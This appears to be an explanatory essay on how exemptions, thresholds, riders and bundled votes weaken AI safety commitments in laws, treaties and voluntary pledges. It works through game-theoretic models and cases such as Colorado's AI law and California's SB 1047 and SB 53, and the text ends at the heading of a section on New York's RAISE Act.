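# How safety commitments are weakened by exemptions in joint agreements and omnibus laws

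## What it means to dilute a safety commitment

A safety commitment is a promise or legal duty to do something that lowers the chance of harm, such as testing a product before sale or reporting accidents. Governments and companies often negotiate these commitments as part of a treaty, a law on many subjects, or a joint pledge by rival companies, and they add exemptions as they bargain. Some exemptions are sensible, but others dilute the commitment by removing much of its effect while leaving the main promise in place. Anyone who reads only the title and the statement of purpose will miss the change.

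In a hypothetical country, twenty companies release a hundred AI models a year, and a bill would require them to test every model for dangerous capabilities before release. During negotiations, legislators add a size threshold that exempts fifteen smaller companies and their sixty models, which account for 10% of the harm that testing could prevent. A research exemption then removes ten models that the large companies label as research releases, which account for another 15%. Finally, legislators add a clause that releases any company from the duty if a rival has put out a model without testing it. If there is a four-in-five chance of this happening in a given year, and released companies then stop testing, the expected protection falls from the remaining 75% to 15%. A chance that high is plausible because the size threshold lets fifteen rivals skip testing. The threshold exempts the most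 models but removes the least protection. Most of the loss comes from the release clause, even though it names no company or model.

*Dilution* is a change to a commitment that lowers the protection people can expect from it while its stated purpose stays the same. The *baseline text* is the earlier draft, existing law or public promise with which one compares the later text. A *carve-out* is an exemption that removes some actors, activities or situations from a duty, as the size threshold and the research exemption do. A *competitive carve-out*, such as the release clause, is one that its drafters justify by what rival companies or countries do, or that the rivals' conduct triggers. A company can also measure danger relative to its competitors. *Marginal risk* is the risk a model adds compared with a stated alternative, such as a competitor's model. A company that promises only to keep marginal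 risk low can therefore release a more dangerous model once a rival has done the same.

### Treaties, omnibus laws and joint pledges

Negotiators usually bargain over a *bundle*, a package of provisions that the parties accept or reject as a whole. Settings differ considerably in who can change the bundle, who can refuse it and what happens after a breach.

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* supplies default rules for agreements among states, which apply where a treaty doesn't set its own. A state may join a treaty with a reservation, a statement that excludes or modifies a provision for that state, unless the treaty forbids this or the reservation is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. Other states can object, but an objection does not by itself keep the treaty from taking effect between the objecting and reserving states. A state that stays silent for twelve months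 generally counts as having accepted the reservation. Every party may take part in negotiating an amendment, but the amendment does not bind a party that declines to join it, so the most reluctant members can remain under the old text when a treaty is strengthened.

A material breach is a repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its purpose. After such a breach, the convention allows the other parties to suspend or end the treaty by unanimous agreement, and a state specially affected by the breach can suspend it towards the violator. If the treaty is of a kind where one party's material breach radically changes the position of all the others, any of them may suspend its own performance. General treaty law thus allows a release when others defect, but this release is far narrower than the one in the invented bill because only a party to the treaty can trigger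 it, and a competitor who never joined cannot.

An *omnibus law* is a single act that covers many subjects or amends many laws at once. Legislators can amend the bill by majority vote before passing it, but in the United States the president must sign or veto a federal bill whole. This makes it useful to attach a *rider*, a provision on another subject, especially to a *must-pass bill*, one that legislators feel unable to reject, such as a budget or a defence authorization. In September 2026, Gold (2026) reported one such attempt in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. An exemption from competition law might help safety by letting rivals agree on precautions, or it might shelter collusion, and attaching it to a defence bill does not determine which. Omnibus laws can also postpone existing duties. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets rules according to the risk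 an AI system poses, and Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, notes that the later Digital Omnibus deferred key obligations under it.

A statute in force binds companies that opposed it as well as those that asked for it, and violations can lead to fines. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) reports fines of up to €35 million or 7% of global revenue under the AI Act. But a new statute can also weaken protection by cancelling existing laws. *Preemption* occurs when federal law displaces state or local law. *Floor preemption* displaces weaker state laws and leaves more protective ones standing, and a *savings clause* lists the laws or powers that the new law leaves untouched. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that combined a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power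 to block unsafe models with an override of state AI laws. Judging whether such a bill raises protection requires reading the state laws it would remove.

Joint pledges have the weakest enforcement mechanisms. Their signatories in this field are usually *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models (each law sets its own threshold for the term). Many also publish a *safety framework*, a policy on which risks the company tests for and what safeguards it will then apply. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, called it a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described it more bluntly as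 an invitation to press ahead and "police yourselves". The accord commits each company to an independent outside auditor or evaluator, which is more than many earlier pledges offered. But as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, it specifies no common auditor or single testing method, and the companies will meet among themselves to set standards.

A signatory to a pledge can generally rewrite its own policy without asking the others. Rost writes that when the AI company Anthropic revised its safety framework in May 2025, in ways that outside observers described as a weakening, no external body could object, demand a justification or impose consequences. He grades voluntary commitments as "failing" on accountability. He says the grade is his own judgement, but the absence of any body with power over the revision is a fact about how such pledges work.

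### Eight ways to weaken a commitment

Most dilution takes one of these forms, and often several together:

- Narrower scope: fewer companies, products or uses fall under the duty.
- Higher threshold: the duty, or the regulator's power to act, begins at a greater size or a greater harm.
- Softer verb: "must test" becomes "should consider testing".
- Later date: the duty stays in the text and starts years afterwards.
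- Weaker proof: a company's own statement replaces an outside check.
- Lower penalty: the fine shrinks, or the company gets time to repair a violation before any fine.
- Displacement of stronger rules: the new text cancels a more protective one.
- Release when others defect: the duty lapses once a rival or another party ignores it.

Colorado's law on AI in decisions about hiring, loans and housing went through at least three of these changes. Westword's *"Massive Amounts of Money" Doomed Colorado's Landmark 2024 AI Law* (2026) reports that the 2024 act required developers and large businesses to take reasonable steps against discrimination, regularly assess risks and publish detailed disclosures. In May 2026 the legislature replaced it with an act that, according to The Colorado Sun's *Colorado's fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026), only requires companies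 to notify consumers that AI is helping to make such a decision and give them an opportunity to appeal. Legislators had already delayed the start date from February to June 2026, and they delayed it again to January 2027.

Colorado's new act also narrowed the law's scope through its definitions. It excludes tools that summarize, organize or translate information for human review, according to Mondaq's *What To Know About Colorado's Repeal And Replacement*. An employer might try to claim this exclusion for a program that summarizes job applications. Yew and colleagues describe the same tactic under the European act, where a firm could add a human reviewer to an AI system and argue that the law no longer covers it, although people tend to over-rely on the advice such systems give.

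The negotiations over penalties had mixed results. They included a "right to cure", which gives a company up to 90 days to fix an alleged violation. The bill's sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, told Colorado Politics (*Colorado lawmakers advance rewrite of 2024 law to regulate artificial intelligence*, 2026) that the only change he requested was to make that right expire after three years. Such an expiry date limits the exemption but doesn't remove it.

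A task force appointed by the governor drafted nearly all of the Colorado text in meetings that were not fully public. Such a process allows *private insertion*, in which a party gets a provision into a text through channels the public cannot see, whatever that party says in public. This does not prove that anyone did so in Colorado.

California's 2025 AI safety law is presented as protecting whistleblowers, but late amendments narrowed who is eligible, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025). Winshell had reported in an earlier article, *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025), that the law as a whole was weaker after lobbying by the technology industry.

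Thresholds that limit the power to intervene deserve particular attention. Anthropic's draft federal bill of autumn 2026 would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Only the Department of Commerce could act, by asking a federal judge in Washington, and other federal agencies could not suspend the model, as Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) sets out. Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that safety advocates objected that the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that the company said it would revise it. The draft would also add national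 duties to test models, publish safety plans and report incidents, while overriding some state laws on disclosure, evaluation and reporting. Whether it counts as dilution therefore depends on which text it is compared with.

### Telling dilution from tailoring

There are good arguments for exemptions, and the most familiar concerns small firms. Bradford (2004), in *Does Size Matter?*, argues that the fixed costs of regulation weigh more heavily on a small business than on a large one, while the benefits of regulating a firm generally grow with its size. His mathematical model supports small-business exemptions under every set of assumptions he tried, though he finds the case more ambiguous once he considers transaction costs and the cumulative effect of regulation. The premise about benefits may not hold in AI, where a company of ten people could cause harm far out of proportion to its size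 by releasing a model able to help with cyberattacks. Kaplow, in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, adds that exempt firms may cause a disproportionate share of the harm, partly because harmful activity moves to them once they are exempt.

It also matters which part of an industry is exempt. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a general-purpose AI developer and the specialists who adapt its technology for particular uses. In the model, a weak safety standard that covers only the specialists can backfire, while suitable standards for both can leave both better off than no regulation. This is a theoretical result about two players, but it is a reason not to assume that a rule covering part of an industry gives a proportionate share of the protection.

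Research exemptions protect work that may have no customers yet and may itself improve safety. To support innovation, the AI Act exempts systems that serve "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Yew and colleagues observe that the wording does not clearly exclude commercial research, so a firm could present product development as research and still comply with the text of the law. Compliance costs, which some estimates put as high as €400,000 for a system, give firms an incentive to do this. Evidence that firms had done so was still scarce when Yew and colleagues wrote, and they rely mostly on precedents from other fields.

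Security can justify keeping test results secret. A public account of how a model helped testers break into a power grid would also help attackers, so a law can reasonably exempt the company from publishing it. But security does not justify exempting the company from running the test or from sending the result to a regulator in confidence. Removing duplicate rules is reasonable when a second audit would find nothing that the first had missed, so the rules' equivalence needs to be verified. An exemption can also widen participation. If a reservation reduces a treaty's protection by a fifth in each member state but doubles the membership from ten equally important states to twenty, total protection rises from ten units to sixteen.

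As a working test, an exemption dilutes a safety commitment if it lowers the expected protection. If expected protection stays the same or rises, the change is tailoring. Dilution is a fair compromise only if the parties have stated the reason for the exemption and the exemption is no wider than that reason justifies.

In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the International Court of Justice tested whether a state's use of an exemption fit the exemption's stated purpose. The 1946 whaling convention exempts the killing of whales "for purposes of scientific research", and Japan relied on that exemption for a large programme in the Southern Ocean. The court held that a state's own view of its programme could not settle whether the exemption applied, and asked whether the programme's design and scale were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives. It did not rule out lethal methods as such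 or base its decision on officials' private motives. But Japan had set a yearly sample of about 850 minke whales, roughly double that of its previous programme, and the court found no evidence that Japan had studied whether non-lethal methods could replace part of the killing. ELAW's *Whaling in the Antarctic (Australia v. Japan)* records the court's conclusion that the permits were not for purposes of scientific research.

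Colorado is a harder case. On paper, the new law clearly provides less protection than the 2024 act it replaced. But the 2024 act had never taken effect, Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Department of Justice were suing over it, and the state's attorney general had agreed to suspend enforcement. People could therefore realistically expect less protection from it than its text provided, and a coalition of labour and consumer groups welcomed the replacement as "a good first step". The stated reason for the change, to make the law more workable for start-ups, employers and technology companies, explains some of the loss. To the extent that this reason rests on the burden for small firms, it does not explain why the largest companies no longer have to assess their risks.

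Judging whether an exemption dilutes a commitment comes midway through the analysis. The analyst first predicts where parties will ask for exemptions, based on what each stands to lose and which of them can refuse the whole agreement or bill. The analyst then compares the new text with its baseline to find what changed, and checks whether each change that lowers protection has a reason and is no wider than that reason requires. If a change fails this test, the analyst traces who asked for it and redrafts the exemption to cover only what its reason requires.

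## Predicting where a bundled deal will be weakened

A party that would lose from an agreement and can block it has both a reason to ask for an exemption and a good chance of getting one. Scholars of fisheries, trade and arms control have developed this idea in several ways. Each of their arguments rests on assumptions that may not hold in a given negotiation, so the analyst needs to know the assumptions as well as the conclusions.

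### The least willing party

In a 1980 book on managing the fisheries of the north-east Atlantic, Arild Underdal argued that if every significant party has to agree to a regulation, and each judges it purely on its merits, the group can adopt only what the "least enthusiastic party" will accept. In *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (2006), Hovi and Sprinz traced this law to three assumptions: a decision needs the consent of every state it will bind, states judge proposals by the consequences they expect, and each state cares only about its own gains.

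The condition about merits matters here because negotiators do not consider each provision in a bundle on its own. Underdal accepted that arguments, political pressure or a side-payment (a benefit offered in return for agreement) can move a reluctant party. An exemption is a convenient side-payment because much of the harm may fall on people outside the negotiation. In later work, he limited the veto to pivotal parties, those without whom the others cannot go ahead. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took effect even though the United States had repudiated it, so the United States was not pivotal.

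Hovi and Sprinz's main objection is that unanimity protects existing arrangements, whether weak or strong. A reluctant party can block a duty before it is adopted, but once the duty is in force and can be changed only by unanimous agreement, the party that most favors it can block any attempt to weaken it. In 1996 and 1997 the British government proposed limiting the effects of European Court of Justice rulings, but the proposal failed because it needed unanimous support. The treaty on trade in endangered species requires two-thirds of the votes to ban trade in a species and two-thirds to lift the ban, so a little over one-third can keep a ban in place.

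Pressure for exemptions should peak when a duty is first adopted and again if it expires and needs renewal. If the exemption itself has an expiry date, however, companies have to win a new vote to keep it. The sponsor of Colorado's bill, for example, proposed that companies' right to cure violations lapse after three years.

A body's formal rules may also be misleading about who holds a veto. Hovi and Sprinz cite data on environmental regimes showing that unanimity or consensus was the formal rule in 47% of cases but the working practice in 79%. A government that does hold a veto may not use it. In European talks during the 1980s on pollution from large combustion plants, Britain was the least ambitious government. Other governments compensated its allies until it stood alone, and it then made concessions.

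Exempting the least willing parties can raise the total effort. Suppose five countries would agree to cut a dangerous activity by at most 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 units respectively. If a single rule must bind all five and any of them can refuse, each will cut 2 units, for a total of 10. If the negotiators exempt the two most reluctant countries and hold the other three to 6 units each, the total is 18. Exempting one or three countries gives 16, so exempting two is best as long as the remaining countries all follow the same standard.

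The gain shrinks if the activity moves to the exempt countries, a danger that Kaplow raised for exempt firms. If such movement offsets more than 44% of the 18 units, less than 10 units remain and the uniform rule would have done better. A full exemption is also broader than necessary, because the two reluctant countries would have accepted duties of 2 and 4 units, which would raise the total to 24.

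Another lesson from Underdal's law, according to Victor (2006) in *Toward Effective International Cooperation on Climate Change*, is that negotiators should limit key agreements to the most important countries. In the example, a treaty among the three willing countries would also produce 18 units. The two reluctant countries would then have no vote on later amendments, but they would also have no duty to report what they do.

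### Why deep promises attract exemptions

Underdal's argument is about which commitments parties will sign, whereas *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) is about whether they will keep them. The paper responds to scholars it calls the managerial school, who had found that states mostly comply with treaties although other states rarely punish violations. These scholars blamed most breaches on ambiguous wording, limited administrative capacity, and social or economic changes that governments could not control. As remedies, they favoured better ways to settle disputes, technical and financial help, and more transparency.

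Downs and colleagues accept that compliance with treaties is high but dispute the inference drawn from it. States choose which treaties to make, and if they mostly choose undemanding ones, high compliance reveals little about whether they would comply with demanding ones. They compare this to judging a school orchestra by its mistakes without asking how difficult the music was. They measure a treaty's difficulty by its *depth of cooperation*, the extent to which it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

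An example with two countries that would each charge a 100% tariff without an agreement illustrates the link between depth and enforcement. A country that cheats gains for one period, and the other country then punishes it by returning to high tariffs for some time. As the tariff cuts get deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of cooperating, so deeper treaties need longer punishments. In this example, two periods of punishment are enough to support a 5% tariff cut, but even permanent punishment supports a cut of only about 37%. The calculation assumes that a benefit one period away is worth 95% of the same benefit today. At that rate, a cheater loses about 1.85 times one period's benefit if cooperation stops for two periods, and 19 times if it stops forever.

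The historical evidence is suggestive. The SALT II arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union required each side to cut launchers and bombers but allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%. In trade, where commitments did deepen, governments strengthened enforcement at the same time. Members of the old trade regime could block rulings against themselves, while the World Trade Organization adopts rulings unless every member objects.

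The argument assumes that parties gain by cheating. If companies only need to agree on a common format for incident reports, none gains by using a different one, so a lack of enforcement does not suggest that the agreement is shallow. Depth is also hard to measure, because it requires guessing what would have happened without the agreement. Downs and colleagues concede that some arms treaties of the late Cold War and its aftermath made large cuts without enforcement provisions. They reply that the collapse of the Soviet system may explain the cuts, which is plausible but hard to test.

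A demanding text with weak enforcement may be unstable. The parties may lower the main promise, keep it and add exemptions, or sign it and cheat. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s set a 33,000-ton limit for aircraft carriers converted from battle cruisers, and the United States built two of nearly 36,000 tons. Stronger enforcement makes cheating less attractive, but it also gives the parties more reason to seek exemptions before they sign. An analyst who sees negotiators add real penalties to a draft should therefore check the definitions and exceptions again.

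### Exits that carry a price

Some exemptions make an agreement last longer. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, study *escape clauses*, which let a country suspend its concessions without breaking the agreement. They argue that governments need these clauses because nobody can foresee how strongly domestic industries will demand protection.

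The model has two identical countries that trade one good. In each period, a random shock changes how hard firms press their government for trade barriers. Each government knows its own current pressure but not the other's, and neither knows the future. A government can comply, defect, or use the escape clause and accept a penalty. It complies when the gain from defecting is smaller than the penalty and uses the clause when the gain is larger. If both exceed a critical level, it leaves the agreement for good.

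An escape clause works best when the penalty for using it is moderate. If the penalty is too low, governments use the clause constantly and the agreement achieves little, and if it is too high, they abandon the agreement after a severe shock. Governments accept a moderate penalty voluntarily to protect their reputation, so an international body only has to verify that they did and inform the others. Rosendorff and Milner add that escape clauses make the first agreement easier to reach, because the parties are not fixing the division of gains forever.

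The paper supports the theory with examples from trade law but does not test it statistically. Traditional escape clauses usually cost more to use than antidumping rules, which let a country tax imports sold at unfairly low prices without compensating the exporter. Governments worldwide had invoked antidumping rules over two thousand times since 1970. Under the main American escape clause, petitioners began 92 cases between 1975 and 1990, and 13 industries received protection. These counts are consistent with the theory but don't prove it, because they cover different places and years.

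Rosendorff and Milner's argument does not support a permanent exemption that parties can use without giving anything up, because nothing would limit its use to emergencies. Private information makes exemptions harder to design. Bagwell and Staiger (2004), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause*, analyse agreements in which governments have private information about political pressure when they carry out their commitments. A government or company in that position could exaggerate its difficulties, and it would have little reason to be honest if it gave up nothing by using the exemption.

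The case for escape clauses is also weaker in safety than in trade. A government can lower a tariff again after three years, but a developer cannot recall an AI model that thousands of people have downloaded. A country that raises a tariff can also compensate the exporters it harms, but the people whom a safety exemption puts at risk usually take no part in the negotiations.

### Packages and the order of votes

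A legislature can adopt an exemption that most of its members oppose. Suppose that legislators Allen, Brown and Clark are considering a safety rule and an exemption from it, which they value as follows:

| Proposal | Allen | Brown | Clark | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rule without exemption | +5 | +5 | −3 | 7 |
| Exemption considered alone | −3 | −3 | +4 | −2 |
| Rule and exemption together | +2 | +2 | +1 | 5 |

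In separate votes, the rule passes by two to one and the exemption fails by two to one. But suppose Clark chairs the committee and decides what reaches a vote. Her threat to block the clean rule is believable because it is worth −3 to her, while no law is worth 0. She offers only the package, and all three vote for it because each prefers it to no law. The legislature ends up with a total value of 5 instead of 7. Anyone who saw only the unanimous vote could not tell that a majority opposed the exemption.

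If Allen could move to delete the exemption, he and Brown would win that vote and then pass the rule without it. The exemption depends on Clark's power to prevent a separate vote. The example also assumes that the members know each other's preferences and that Allen and Brown cannot bring the rule back through another committee or in a later session. If they could bring it back later, they would have much less reason to accept Clark's offer.

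*Vote trading*, or logrolling, is an exchange in which legislators support each other's proposals. If Clark didn't control the agenda, she would get nothing in return for her vote on this rule, because it passes without her. If the rule needed unanimous support, or if Allen needed her vote on another bill, she could demand the exemption in exchange. Members who trade votes on separate bills must trust each other to keep the bargain. A package removes the need for that trust because they vote on everything at once.

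The usual defence of vote trading is that ordinary majority voting ignores how much each member cares. If the exemption were worth 8 to Clark instead of 4, the package would have a total value of 9, more than the clean rule. The defence works only if the values legislators place on the outcomes reflect the interests of everyone the decision affects. A member may value an exemption highly because one large employer wants it, while the people at risk live in other districts and have never heard of it.

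The order of votes can matter even when every member has a veto. Hovi and Sprinz describe two members who both prefer either of two reforms to no change, but one favours the modest reform and the other the ambitious one. If the ambitious reform comes to a vote first, the member who favours the modest one can veto it, confident that the other will then accept the modest reform. If the modest reform comes first, the other member can veto it and get the ambitious reform in the same way. This works only if each member can predict the other's next vote and neither can credibly threaten to end the talks.

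A must-pass bill gives the agenda-setter even more power. Suppose a budget is worth 10 to each of the three legislators. If Clark attaches the exemption to it, Allen and Brown each still gain 7 by voting yes, so she can pass the exemption without offering the safety rule in return.

### Rules that cover only part of a supply chain

Exemptions may also lower safety by changing the behaviour of companies that the rule never covered. Laufer and colleagues model this with a developer of general-purpose AI and a specialist who adapts its technology. A regulator first announces a minimum safety level for one or both companies. The companies then agree how to share the revenue, the developer decides how safe to make the technology, and the specialist can make it safer. Each company tries to maximise its profit, and if either withdraws, both earn nothing.

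In the simplest version, revenue equals the final safety level, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the two companies share revenue equally and face no regulation, each adds 0.25, so the final level is 0.5. Each earns 0.25 in revenue, pays 0.0625 in costs and keeps 0.1875.

Suppose the regulator requires the specialist to reach 0.4 and requires nothing of the developer. If the developer does no safety work, the specialist will still raise the level from 0 to 0.4, since it earns 0.2 at a cost of 0.16. The developer receives 0.2 at no cost, which is more than it earned before. Final safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and the specialist loses most of its profit because the regulation has allowed the developer to pass its safety work to the specialist.

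With an equal revenue split, the rule reduces safety for any minimum above 0.375 and below 0.5. A lower minimum gives the developer too little revenue to make the switch worthwhile. At 0.5 or above, the rule can't reduce safety as long as both companies stay in the market. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with quadratic costs, some minimum below the unregulated level will reduce safety whenever the companies share the revenue and only the specialist faces the rule. The range of minimums that reduce safety is wider when the developer takes a larger share. They found the same pattern in simulations that added the technology's performance as a second quality.

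Regulating both companies can avoid the problem. In one worked example, the regulator requires the developer to reach a safety level of 0.5 and the specialist to raise it to 1. Final safety is double its unregulated level, and each company's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. Without regulation, both companies would have liked to promise this much safety work, but the specialist would have gained by doing less once the developer had finished.

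These results depend on customers paying for safety and on the regulator enforcing the minimum perfectly. The model also has no rival developers. If customers in the simple version paid nothing for safety, neither company would invest in it without regulation, and no rule could make matters worse. An analyst of a real bill should compare the proposed minimum with current practice and check who must meet it. An exemption for general-purpose developers is suspect if the bill keeps only modest duties for the firms that adapt those developers' models.

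### Signs of pressure, and how they mislead

The most useful sign that a deal will be weakened is a party that can refuse the whole agreement and would pay heavily to comply with it. High costs do not prove that the party asked for an exemption. It may accept the duty in return for something else, or give way once it is isolated, as Britain did. It may also exaggerate its costs to get better terms. Some companies even favour strict rules, because the rules bind their partners or cost their rivals more. A party's power to refuse also depends on what it would get if the talks failed. A company that faces stricter state laws without a federal deal has less power to refuse than its public statements suggest.

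Deadlines help whoever controls the draft. A member who first sees an exemption on the last day may have to accept it or lose the whole agreement. But a deadline also weakens the party that would lose most if the deal failed, which may be the one that wants the exemption. In Colorado, the approaching start date of the 2024 act should have favoured its defenders, since they could wait for it to take effect, but they had less to gain from waiting because enforcement was suspended.

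A must-pass bill is another warning sign, but an analyst can use it only to see where changes might be made, not to predict whether they will strengthen or weaken safety commitments. The bill can carry safety measures as easily as exemptions, and leaders may drop a controversial provision if it threatens the bill's passage.

When negotiators draft in private, opponents of an exemption may not learn of it until the package is complete. Private talks can also help parties make concessions they could not defend in public, including ones that favor safety. Public drafting gives only limited reassurance, because a company can openly weaken a text when few people understand the technical definition it proposes to change.

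When a rival is outside the deal, the parties inside it can argue that they need exemptions to compete. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) describes how officials and AI companies in the United States and China present safety rules as a handicap in a race. He argues that this reasoning assumes that a technological lead will last, that rules slow development considerably, and that racing without them makes a country safer. He rejects all three assumptions. Against the first, he points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. That weakens the case for expecting a lasting lead, but a government could also cite it as evidence that its rival is close enough to overtake.

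Competition from companies outside the agreement is a poor reason for an exemption when the duty would hardly slow anyone down. A company that has to report accidents to a regulator in confidence, for example, loses little time and gives competitors no information. The case for an exemption is stronger when a duty delays releases by months, but even then the analyst should ask how much business would move to competitors and whether a narrower exemption would prevent that loss.

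## Comparing drafts to find what was lost

Knowing where negotiators are likely to weaken a text helps an analyst decide which clauses to read first, but only a comparison of versions can establish what changed. The comparison works best in this order:

1. Choose the baseline text.
2. Match the clauses of the two versions by what they do, since drafters often renumber or reorganize a text.
3. For each pair, record who must act, what triggers the duty, what the duty is, how a company proves that it complied, the deadline and the penalty.
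4. Read the definitions and exemptions, then go back and correct the earlier entries.
5. Estimate the combined effect of the changes.

The analyst compares definitions after duties because a definition has an effect only through the duties that use it. Narrowing the meaning of "incident", for example, affects only the duties that use the word.

### Choosing the baseline

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, a lighter bill from the same sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of the new law, so SB 53 looks like a retreat when compared with the vetoed bill. It is still a clear gain over the law in force before it, because it was the first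 law of its kind in the United States.

A first draft can be a poor baseline because its sponsor may ask for more than he expects to get. It may also be less strict than later versions. An early draft of SB 1047 exempted developers from some duties if they could reasonably rule out that a model had hazardous capabilities. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee later proposed removing this exemption and requiring outside audits from 2028, and the bill that passed brought the audits forward to 2026. An analyst who starts from the first draft will find that the legislature added an audit requirement in 2024, while one who starts from the bill as passed will find that SB 53 dropped the requirement.

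A 2025 Assembly committee analysis describes an earlier version of SB 53 that applied to developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue and required them to disclose whether they could shut down a model in an emergency. The enacted law puts its main duties only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue and does not require that disclosure.

Existing law can be a weak baseline because, where it imposes no duty, almost any new duty is an improvement. A public promise may be too vague for a direct comparison. For example, a company's promise of "independent testing" of its models could mean testing by an outside laboratory or merely by a separate team within the company. The analyst can compare the new text with both readings, but should say the promise was broken only if the text falls short of the weaker one.

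The sponsor of a weaker bill can also argue that the stricter one would never have become law. Suppose the strict bill would provide 60 units of protection but has a one-in-four chance of enactment, while the weaker bill would provide 30 units and has a nine-in-ten chance. The expected protection is 15 units for the strict bill and 27 for the weaker one. This is a good argument if the odds are right, but opponents of the strict bill have an incentive to exaggerate the threat of a veto.

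It helps to compare the final text with existing law, to see whether people are better protected than before, and with the last version that a full legislature approved, to see what later bargaining removed. A majority vote for that version is some evidence that its demands were realistic, although legislators may vote for a bill because they expect the governor to veto it.

### California's SB 1047 and SB 53

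The table compares *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) with *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), using the texts in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. Both define large models by the number of calculations used in training, with a threshold of 10^26, or 1 followed by 26 zeros.

| | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53, enacted | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing costs, plus some expensive adaptations | Over 10^26 operations, counting later modifications, at any cost | Slightly stronger |
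| Companies with the main duties | Every developer of such a model | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Weaker |
| Dangerous models | No release, and no use beyond training and testing, at an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban, but the company must follow its own safety framework | Weaker |
| Shutdown | Ability to shut the model down fully, before training starts | No duty | Weaker |
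| Audit | Independent audit every year from 2026 | No duty | Weaker |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Mostly weaker |
| Harm threshold | Mass casualties or, for some kinds of harm, $500 million in damage | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident | Mixed |
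| Maximum fine | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% for later violations, but only after harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation, with no need to show harm | Mixed |

SB 53 mainly requires a company to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover ten topics, including when a model becomes dangerous and what the company will do about it, but the company decides what to say on each. One topic is the use of outside assessors, and a company could arguably comply by explaining that it rarely uses any. If it weakens the framework, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Under SB 1047, a company would also have written its own safety plan, but an auditor would have checked its compliance, and the bill's ban on unreasonable risk would have applied whatever the plan contained.

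The harm thresholds are harder to compare. The figure for damage doubled, but SB 1047 did not define "mass casualties", so it is unclear whether SB 53's "more than 50 people" is higher or lower. SB 1047 also covered attacks on critical infrastructure in which a model gave a person precise instructions. SB 53 covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so a catastrophe caused by a human hacker with an AI assistant would probably fall outside it. SB 53 does cover autonomous attacks on targets other than critical infrastructure, but its requirement of a "single incident" could exclude three related attacks that each cause $400 million in damage, even though their total exceeds the threshold.

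For a model with $200 million in computing costs, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one. SB 53 allows up to $1 million. However, under SB 1047 the attorney general could have fined a developer for failing to publish its safety plan only if harm or an imminent threat resulted, though he could otherwise have asked a court to order publication. Under SB 53 he can fine a large developer for this even if no harm or threat has resulted. SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

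In the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), he also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. SB 53 has the same size threshold and also ignores the setting, so these objections cannot explain why it dropped SB 1047's audit and shutdown duties. Newsom's concern about slowing innovation explains more of that change.

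Wiener called the veto a "setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations", as GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California's AI safety bill* reports. He then rebuilt the proposal around transparency. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that a report commissioned by the governor, which emphasized transparency and reporting, may have encouraged Wiener to go ahead. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* reports that Anthropic supported SB 53 after reflecting on the failure of SB 1047, although it would have preferred a federal law.

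The Assembly committee defended the revenue threshold as a way to spare start-ups. As in Colorado, that does not explain why the largest companies were excused, in this case from an audit that would probably cost little compared with a training run of more than $100 million. Winshell is right that California traded away both safety and liability provisions. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general seek damages, including punitive damages, while SB 53 provides only for the fine.

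Still, SB 53 is not a clear case of dilution, because its stated purpose changed along with its contents. SB 1047 had "Safe and Secure Innovation" in its title, while SB 53 has "Transparency", which is mostly what the law provides.

### New York's RAISE Act

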